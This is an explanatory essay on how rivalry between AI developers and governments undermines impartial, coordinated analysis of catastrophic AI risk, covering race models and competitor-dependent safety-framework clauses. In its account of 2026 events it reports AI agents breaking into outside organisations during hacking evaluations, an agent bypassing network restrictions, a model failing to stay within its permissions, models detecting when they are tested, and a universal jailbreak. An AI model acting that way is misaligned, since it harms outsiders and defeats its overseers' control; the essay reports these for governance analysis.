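# Why competition between countries and companies may prevent unbiased, coordinated analysis of AI danger

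## What impartial and coordinated risk analysis would require

The companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also know most about its dangers. They compete for customers, investors and staff, while their governments compete for economic and military advantage. AI governance researchers, who study the rules and institutions that steer how people develop and use AI, ask whether this rivalry distorts what companies and governments learn about the dangers or keeps them from reaching a common view. They worry most about catastrophic risk, the chance that an AI system causes or enables very large-scale harm, such as mass deaths or loss of human control.

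### Basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A model is the trained program inside a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, gives examples of frontier models from eight companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent in China.

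Developers study danger mainly through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. On one test cited in the California report, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. A developer's response to such a result depends on its safety framework, the published rules on which dangers it tests for and how it will respond when it finds them. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must protect the model more strongly. In early 2025, Anthropic set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A few months later, it added safeguards to its new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed the stronger protection.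 Such safeguards are mitigations, measures that lower the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use or restricting who has access. Developers describe their tests, the risks and the safeguards in a system card, a report they publish with the model.

### Impartiality and coordination

Risk analysis is impartial if its result does not depend on what the assessor stands to gain or lose. It is coordinated if assessors share definitions, methods and findings, so that each group can interpret the others' results. In Bommasani and colleagues' account, the history of tobacco includes an example of each property without the other.

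In the 1950s, separate research teams with no financial stake in cigarette sales found that smokers died earlier and more often of lung cancer. A 1954 American Cancer Society study found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. The work was impartial, but the teams had no common programme, and the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer only in 1964. The manufacturers, by contrast, worked together. In 1954 they funded public statements that stressed scientific uncertainty, while research they paid for privately confirmed the harm. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not attribute the tobacco companies' motives to AI developers.

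Agreement among assessors is weak evidence when they all have the same stake in the answer. Disagreement is also hard to interpret when assessors measure different things, which is closer to the current situation in AI. Bommasani and colleagues found no common standards for measuring how much AI adds to what a person can do. In 2025, OpenAI's "high" threshold for biology concerned meaningful help to novices in creating known biological threats, while Anthropic's threshold covered four classes of weapon and included deploying them. A model could cross one threshold and not the other, so a reader comparing the two companies' system cards could not easily tell whether the models differed or only the definitions did.

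### Five ways in which rivalry interferes

Rivalry can shift the standard of acceptable risk. In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that might pose catastrophic risk. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, the revised policy promises delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Under such a rule, even if the evaluation is honest, the same result can lead to a delay in one month and a release in another, depending on what a competitor has done in between.

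Secrecy is a separate problem. A company's safety findings often reveal how its product works or what it will sell next, and a government may treat a model's ability to break into networks as a military secret. When research is kept secret, a company can misrepresent sound findings to the public. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, and their results agreed with those of independent academics, yet the company publicly called such projections speculative. Some secrecy is still justified, because a detailed account of how a model helps to make a weapon would help someone to make one.

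Outside assessors depend on the companies they assess. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a whole class of forbidden requests, in six hours. OpenAI said that it had fixed the fault and that its own external testers had confirmed this. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not properly test the final version. Outsiders therefore had to take the company's word for the fix, though this does not mean that the released model was unsafe. OpenAI also had no duty to act on the institute's findings. Assessors can depend on developers for money too, most directly when a developer pays its own auditor.

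Rivalry also affects which questions researchers study. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that a company will invest in safety only until the same money would earn more elsewhere, and that it reaches this point sooner in a race because speed becomes more valuable. Faults that customers notice, such as false answers, will probably get attention first. Research on whether a model will refuse to help a stranger make a pathogen has a weaker commercial case, because a customer gains little from knowing that it will.

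People also use findings about danger against their rivals, as in the dispute over selling advanced chips to China. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, an opinion piece of April 2026, accused the head of the chip maker Nvidia of dodging questions about whether AI models have dangerous capabilities, because admitting that they do would weaken his case for selling chips to Chinese companies. The same article cited the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos as a reason for the United States to protect its lead. Rivalry can therefore lead exporters to understate the danger and those who want to hold China back to overstate it. An interested party may still be right, but its claims need checking, which requires access to the evidence.

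### Why catastrophic risk is more exposed

Analysis of ordinary product risks has some protection against these pressures. When Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles in 2018 over a possible brake fault, engineers could inspect the part, and courts and regulators had long experience with brake failures. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure have together made companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

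Catastrophic risk from AI has no comparable record of past events. Bommasani and colleagues, drawing on an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, separate harms with established evidence (scams, biased decisions, privacy violations) from harms with growing but still unclear evidence. The second group includes AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control. Some experts think these dangers are decades away, while others think society-wide harm could come within months. When informed judgements differ this widely, an assessor can choose a convenient one without saying anything plainly false. Evaluations only partly narrow the range, because recent models can often detect when they are being tested, and the test may then understate the harm they could do in use.

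Policymakers then face what the Bengio report calls an evidence dilemma. Measures taken early may prove useless or unnecessary, but by the time there is proof, it may be too late to act. Competition pushes policymakers toward waiting, because the losses from delaying a release are immediate and certain.

The other difference is that a buyer who fears a faulty product can refuse to pay for it, whereas a catastrophe would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the company, including future generations, who have no means of penalising it. Liability law does not fully solve this problem, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. If a firm worth $500 billion caused damage of $5 trillion, it could cover at most a tenth, and its owners would have a financial reason to count only that tenth when they weighed the risk. Askell and colleagues expect companies to underweight extreme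 losses for this reason. They also acknowledge that a company does consider disasters large enough to harm itself and its own customers, though it perhaps gives them too little weight.

### Safety as a collective action problem

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, expect competition to erode responsible development, including risk analysis. By responsible development they mean, among other things, testing a system while building it, assessing its effects before release, and being willing to delay or abandon it. In their account, one company gains speed by spending less on safety, its rivals cut their own spending to keep up, and all of them end up in roughly the same positions as before with more dangerous products. This is a collective action problem because each company believes it does better by cutting safety spending, even though every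 company would be better off if none did.

They describe the choice with four payoffs. Let *a* be what a company gets if it and its rival both develop responsibly, *b* if it alone does so, *c* if it alone cuts corners, and *d* if both cut corners. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the rival's developing responsibly. It is then rational for the company to do the same if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

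Five conditions for cooperation follow:

- High trust: the company thinks it likely that its rival will develop responsibly (*p* is high).
- Shared upside: it expects to gain a great deal if both do so (*a* is high).
- Low exposure: it loses little if it holds back and the rival does not (*b* is not too low).
- Low advantage: it gains little by cutting corners while the rival holds back (*c* is low).
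- Shared downside: it expects to do badly if both cut corners (*d* is low).

Some invented numbers show how the conditions interact. With *a* = 10, *b* = 0, *c* = 8 and *d* = 4, the company should cooperate if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. If *c* rises to 9, because a small gain in speed now wins more of the market, the company must be more than 80% sure. At *c* = 11, it should not cooperate even if it is certain that its rival will, and only a change in the payoffs, such as a fine, would help. Askell and colleagues therefore expect close competition between the leading companies to make cooperation harder. Differing beliefs about the risk also make it harder, because a company that thinks the danger is small sees little harm in cutting corners, and its more cautious rivals know this. Poor risk analysis therefore contributes to the race as well as resulting from it.

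A dispute in early 2026 illustrates how restraint can expose a company to losing business to a competitor. Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, though it said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. Restraint also benefited Anthropic, as Axios reported that Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days.

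The theory has limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. They assume at least a moderate advantage to being first, but in many industries later entrants do better. They also model companies as caring only about profit, though they don't believe this is true. Finally, the theory models a single round of the game, which makes the outlook too bleak, because real companies meet repeatedly and can reward or punish one another's conduct.

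The paper proposes correcting false beliefs about the risks and about rivals' interests, doing joint research, allowing more outside oversight, and tying rewards or penalties to safety standards. Companies could do all this and still compete on their products. Government enforcement may help such cooperation last. The US nuclear power industry's own inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, and Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because the nuclear body works with a government regulator that can impose sanctions.

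### How close the race is

By the available measures, the leading developers are very close. Epoch AI, a research organisation whose index of model capability combines the results of more than 50 tests, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models led after it up to June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. Epoch counts any increase in score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, so the true leads were probably somewhat longer. Still, on these figures, a company that delayed a leading model by two months for further testing would usually have lost the lead before it finished. The pace has not obviously slowed since. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

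The gap between countries is larger but still small. Transformer estimated in April 2026 that the US led China by about seven months, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek placed its V4 model three to six months behind the frontier.

The sums at stake have also grown. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. Not all of this money goes to AI, but the companies need a return on investments of this size, and a finding that delays a major model also delays that return.

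## What models of an AI race predict about safety and information

Askell and colleagues' payoffs show when a company will hold back, but not how much safety it gives up when a rival is close behind or what changes when companies learn more about one another. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have built mathematical models of technology races to answer the last two questions. These researchers disagree about whether openness between rivals lowers the danger, mainly because they make different assumptions about how races are won.

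### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a model that much of the later work extends or disputes. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the losers' precautions.

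A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only with a safety level below *s* − Δ. It has two options:

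- Concede. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, so the follower's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
- Undercut. The follower wins with a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff.

The follower concedes if *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses

*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

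Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for any number of teams, with Δ as the gap between the top two.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3, which it would prefer to conceding and getting nothing. At enmity 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.4 with the same lead. The follower then gets 0.2 by conceding and slightly less by undercutting. The race is completely safe if the lead is at least as large as the enmity, while two exactly matched teams take no precautions.

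### Why information raises the danger in this model

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), each team knows only its own, or every team knows everyone's. Each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a number µ. The higher µ is, the more skill counts compared with cutting corners. For two teams with enmity 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

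| What the teams know | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% |
| Everyone's | 42% |

A team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning with all its precautions in place. If it lowers its safety a little, it becomes slightly more likely to win, but it also adds risk to a victory it may well have had anyway. With these numbers, the expected loss from the added risk is at least as large as the expected gain from the better odds, so the team keeps all its precautions.

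When each team knows only its own capability, a team takes risks if it is weak. But a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is fairly unlikely. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the race is dangerous whenever the top two are close, which happens more often. Races with a clear leader are safer when capabilities are known, but not by enough to offset the added danger in close races.

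The ranking depends on the parameter values. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 67% if each team knows every team's capability and 78% if each knows only its own. The risk is still lowest, at 50%, when no team knows any capability, including its own.

Read literally, the race model is an argument against publishing evaluations of what an AI system can do, because rivals can use the results to judge how close they are. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could keep such knowledge secret when enmity is high or when skill matters a great deal, but they add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement would need.

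### Whether small leads decide the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that public information is the most dangerous kind only when small leads decide the race. Their model, in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, keeps the trade-off between safety and performance but adds luck. They use "decisiveness" to mean how much a lead affects the chance of winning. The race in Armstrong and colleagues' model is as decisive as possible, because the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference.

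Information about rivals can make a race safer or more dangerous. Teams that discover they are far apart compete less, while teams that discover they are close cut corners. In a highly decisive race, the added corner-cutting outweighs the reduced competition. In a moderately decisive race, the reverse is true, and revealing capabilities is safer than keeping them private. When luck matters most, cutting corners helps a team so little that the race is safe whatever the teams know.

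Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the risk, since a company that comes second can still cause a disaster. This makes the race more dangerous overall, because each team relies partly on the other's precautions and takes fewer of its own. They point out that leading AI companies regularly published their capabilities while still investing in safety, contrary to what the earlier model predicts. They warn readers against changing their minds too much because of any one model, including their own.

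The AI race has not been very decisive so far, which favours openness. According to Epoch AI's figures, leading models now typically hold first place for only weeks, and losing it has not put OpenAI, Google or Anthropic out of the race. The race could become more decisive if AI systems take over much of AI research, because a lead of a few months might then grow instead of disappearing.

### The number of competitors

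Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of them into speed, and existential risk rises.

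When the number of firms exceeds a certain threshold, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained why in an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026). A firm that drops out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Extra resources for each firm lower the risk below the same threshold and raise it above, so limiting every company's computing power is not always safer.

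*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three co-authors, found instead that the race is most reckless with two competitors and becomes less so as more join. In the model, each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, and the player with the loosest restrictions determines the chance of a catastrophe. The benefit of loosening them slightly is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of players. This falls from 0.25 for two players to 0.16 for five, because with more rivals a small improvement is less likely to change who wins. The effect is clearest when the prize is small compared with the loss in a catastrophe.

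The two models differ partly because Polborn's players do not have to divide a fixed stock of resources. Neither result by itself justifies merging companies or breaking them up. Polborn also finds that the player who most wants to win sets the level of danger for everyone, however cautious the rest are.

### When two companies slow down together

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect that if one company credibly commits to slower and safer development, its competitors will slow down too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find that this depends on how large the risk is and on what the company expects its rival to do.

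In the model, two companies each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Safety, which includes alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Pacing means advancing no faster than safety. When the more advanced company gets ahead of safety, both companies face a risk of disaster, which would permanently end their profits. A company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises.

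Let λ be the risk of disaster from racing, expressed as a constant rate. There are three possibilities:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies race, and permanent pacing is not stable.
- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and constant racing is not.

The term 1 − *g* is the extra speed from racing. A company's profits grow at α − β per unit of progress if the companies advance together, and at α if it advances alone. A company gains by racing when the risk is low, even though its rival races too, but when the risk is high, the leader gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does.

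In one example α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. With λ at 0.9, the companies could settle into either pattern. If they start level with safety and with each other, each would get 0.40 per unit of initial profit from pacing and about 0.345 from racing. If one company has a small lead and slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing, the first company gets 0.3396, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have had by racing from the start. The loss is small, but a company that expects its rival to race would still choose to race.

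Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn of a breach only after some delay. By then the company that broke the agreement has a lasting lead. In the middle range of risk, pacing can survive only if this delay is short enough. With the numbers above and a constant risk of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's condition limits the delay to about 0.6 of the time a racing company needs to gain one unit of capability. Monitoring doesn't affect whether pacing is possible when the risk is below the middle range, because companies then do better by racing whatever the delay, or above it, because pacing then holds at any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access to a company's staff, systems and records, could shorten the delay.

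More monitoring is not always better, however. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier model, assumes that a company that stops cannot start again and that each company suspects the other may never stop. If detection is slow, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium. If detection gets faster, a company loses less by waiting to see its rival stop first, so both may wait. With moderate trust, faster detection can therefore rule out an early stop, though even faster detection makes one possible again. If trust is low enough, the companies always race until disaster.

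These results and those of Emery-Xu and colleagues concern different kinds of information, so they conflict less directly than they may seem to. In the older models, a company learns where its rival stands before both choose their precautions, while in Fudenberg and Koh's models it learns whether the rival is still holding back. In practice, a test of an unreleased model would reveal both, so a monitoring scheme that supports an agreement could also show two companies that they are nearly level.

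### How large the effects could be

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models a race between three companies, from the point where AI automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and raises the chance of a catastrophe, which would destroy all three companies' stakes. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. The common rule in the table sets the same share for every company, at the level that is best for them jointly.

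| Arrangement | Months to the end point | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 18 | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 15 | 81% |
| Common rule, three companies | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 30 | 47% |

A company acting alone reduces the risk much less than the common rule would. If one of the three adopts the share the rule would set, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% of computing power to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, and this drop is about 27% of the reduction the rule would bring if it bound everyone.

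Racing companies demand a large safety gain before they accept delay. Gan calculates that the industry as a whole would accept one more month of delay if it cut the accumulated risk by 0.25 percentage points, while a racing company would want a cut of 8.3 points. About 0.5 points of the difference arise because each company counts only a third of the danger it adds, and the other 7.5 come from the commercial reward for arriving early. The model also implies that the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, would not slow the race, because the accord sets no limit on speed.

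The figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the commercial prize so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 4%, a much smaller gain. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no prize of the kind he models would produce the assumed race. The common rule is also extreme, since it leaves 0.06% of computing power for capability research.

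Gan also leaves out foreign rivals. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), governments may face the same choice as companies, because a country has less reason to adopt safety measures that slow it down if it thinks other countries are not adopting them.

### The unilateralist's curse

Armstrong and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh, and Gan all assume that companies know how their actions affect the chance of disaster, but real developers have to estimate this. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that honest estimates can still lead to a biased decision when any member of a group can act alone. The member that acts is usually the one with the most favourable estimate, which is probably too favourable.

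Suppose five developers could each release the same kind of model, and each independently estimates the risk. Their estimates are correct on average, with normally distributed random errors. The lowest of the five estimates will then be, on average, 1.16 standard deviations below the true risk. If the true risk is 10% and the standard deviation is 3 percentage points, the most optimistic developer will on average estimate 6.5%. If it releases the model, everyone faces the true 10% risk. The gap grows with the number of developers, from 0.56 standard deviations for two to 1.42 for eight.

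This happens without any dishonesty or commercial pressure. Each developer's analysis is impartial, and the bias arises because the developers do not coordinate. If the five pooled their estimates and acted on the average, that average would be unbiased, and its typical error would be less than half that of a single estimate. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that members of a group share what they know and be reluctant to act alone when the others would not. Rivals who keep their tests secret cannot easily follow this advice.

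The curse weakens as developers' errors become more correlated. Developers use similar tests and read the same research, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. If half of the variance in their errors is common to all five, the gap falls from 1.16 to about 0.82 standard deviations, though pooling their estimates would not remove the shared mistakes. If every developer could veto a release, the most pessimistic one would decide, and the group would err in the opposite direction by blocking some models that were safe enough.

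### The models and the events of 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support.

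These appeals fit the assumption that companies would accept restraint if their rivals did. Hassabis and Amodei had already said this at the World Economic Forum in January, and Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. But public statements are easy to make, so they are weak evidence that companies would accept restraint. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support regulation because common rules relieve the pressure to keep up with rivals. Critics of the appeals have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies.

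The training pauses set the companies back more than public statements would have. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. According to Axios, OpenAI then paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during faulty evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

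OpenAI paused again in September, halting training of its top AI models after an agent got past network restrictions during training, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that the company had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

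The pauses are hard to reconcile with Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that the slightest lead wins. Under their formula, companies as closely matched as OpenAI and Anthropic would take almost no precautions, yet both gave up weeks of work. The pauses fit better with Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, in which a lead is less decisive, because a few weeks' delay was unlikely to drop either company from among the leaders.

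The assumption that a disaster ends the game also looks too simple. The pauses followed accidents that the companies survived and could learn from. A model that attacks outsiders is a legal and commercial problem for its developer, so OpenAI had reasons to stop regardless of what its rivals did. The company said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026).

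For the same reason, the pauses are weak evidence about whether restraint spreads from one company to another. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, a few days after OpenAI's second pause, but it must have done most of the training earlier. The known pauses lasted weeks and did not stop OpenAI and Anthropic from releasing flagship models in November, while Gan's common rule would add more than four years.

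Both companies were also near the front when they paused, and a company that was losing might behave differently. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices in a simple race game to falling behind an opponent. This is weak evidence about real companies because the game was short, the players' choices put only themselves at risk, and the researchers did not preregister the analyses behind their main findings.

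The attack on Hugging Face also casts doubt on the assumption, in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis of deployment delays, that a model creates risk and profit only once a company releases it. The attack happened during an evaluation, so a danger can reach outsiders before there is a product to inspect. Shelving a release does not remove this danger if the company keeps using the model internally, and it does not show rivals whether research has slowed.

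The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra avoided the unilateralist's curse only for OpenAI. Another developer with a similar model could run its own tests, estimate a lower risk and release the model. Pooling estimates would make this less likely, but the other developer would first need to know what OpenAI had found.

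## Company safety rules that depend on what competitors do

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra based on tests of that model. Several developers have written rules under which such a decision can also depend on a competitor's model. These rules allow a developer to weaken its mitigations if a competitor releases an equally dangerous system with weaker ones. Developers justify the rules in terms of marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline.

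### Marginal risk and its baselines

The absolute risk from a model is the total chance that it leads to harm. This is very hard to estimate for catastrophes, because they are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. Comparisons are easier, since researchers can test whether novices plan a biological attack better with a model than without it, even if they cannot say how likely an attack is.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, describe four possible baselines:

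- human performance on the same task
- the world at an earlier date, for example when only the models of 2023 existed
- the company's own previous model
- a competitor's model

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success without AI, 4% with a company's previous model, and 6% with either the company's new model or a competitor's. The new model's marginal risk is then five percentage points compared with no AI, two compared with the previous model, and zero compared with the competitor's model.

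The nuclear and transport industries also use marginal risk. In European transport, for example, a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A competitor's model is an unusual baseline because it can justify less protection than a company already has. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures by arguing that another airline had killed more people. The closest parallel they find is research on viruses, where one more laboratory working on a familiar virus may add little risk, but those laboratories work under strict regulation.

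### The clauses in October 2025

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found explicit or implicit comparisons with competitors' models in at least six of them, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a model with "high" or "critical" capability without comparable protection. The first version, from 2023, had no such clause. Before making a change, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause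 when it appeared.

These conditions apply only to a formal adjustment. In ordinary release decisions, OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the "baseline risk" from rivals' models that have crossed the thresholds, along with any public evidence of their safeguards. As written, the framework would let a rival's weak safeguards influence a release without an announcement.

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the critical level. In August 2026, while the rewrite was still under way, it found that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes stronger monitoring and isolation of its models but does not say whether the clause on rivals will stay.

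Google DeepMind's first safety rules, from 2024, also had no clause about competitors. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of certain protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed this sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower one, which let it adjust its recommended level of security against model theft if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

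Under Meta's threshold, a model counted as a critical risk only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this definition means that if two equally dangerous models are available, neither is critical, because an attacker could use the other. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

The other two companies made looser comparisons. Microsoft considered how much a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amazon compared its models with public research and existing tools such as internet search, but it is unclear whether those tools include rivals' models.

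Regulators have not settled whether such comparisons are acceptable. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies consider open models when deciding how well to secure their own. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether companies may do the same with safety mitigations.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before its models reached the next level of danger. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, which served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

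Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that it would soon cause a global catastrophe unless stopped, in a case where AI would help with the defence. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with government authorities.

In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. It could now lower its own requirements if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The justification was that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. If it lowered its requirements, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the clause, although the company continued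 to describe the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required strict protections but allowed an exception if a competitor was reckless. Version 3.0, released that month, went further. It separated what Anthropic would do regardless of other companies from what it thought the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promised to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other companies did not.

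Competitors' behavior affects company safety rules most for the most capable models. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic said it would maintain its existing protections and expected to keep meeting the standard it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that could automate AI research, it recommended that every developer show that even state-backed attackers could not steal or misuse the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself planned to carry out ambitious security research, monitor its internal AI development and publish reports with outside review. It said it could not guarantee by itself that AI this advanced would be safe.

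Anthropic explained its reasons in the policy, and they also appear in the later *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July. It argued that total risk depends on all developers, so a careful company that paused while others continued could leave the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

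Version 3.4 contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
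- If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor introduces a much better mitigation that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay a model.

A competitor's conduct can therefore raise Anthropic's standards as well as lower them. But the company does not promise to delay if a close competitor has weak safeguards, even though race models predict more danger when rivals are close. For cases outside the list, it says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

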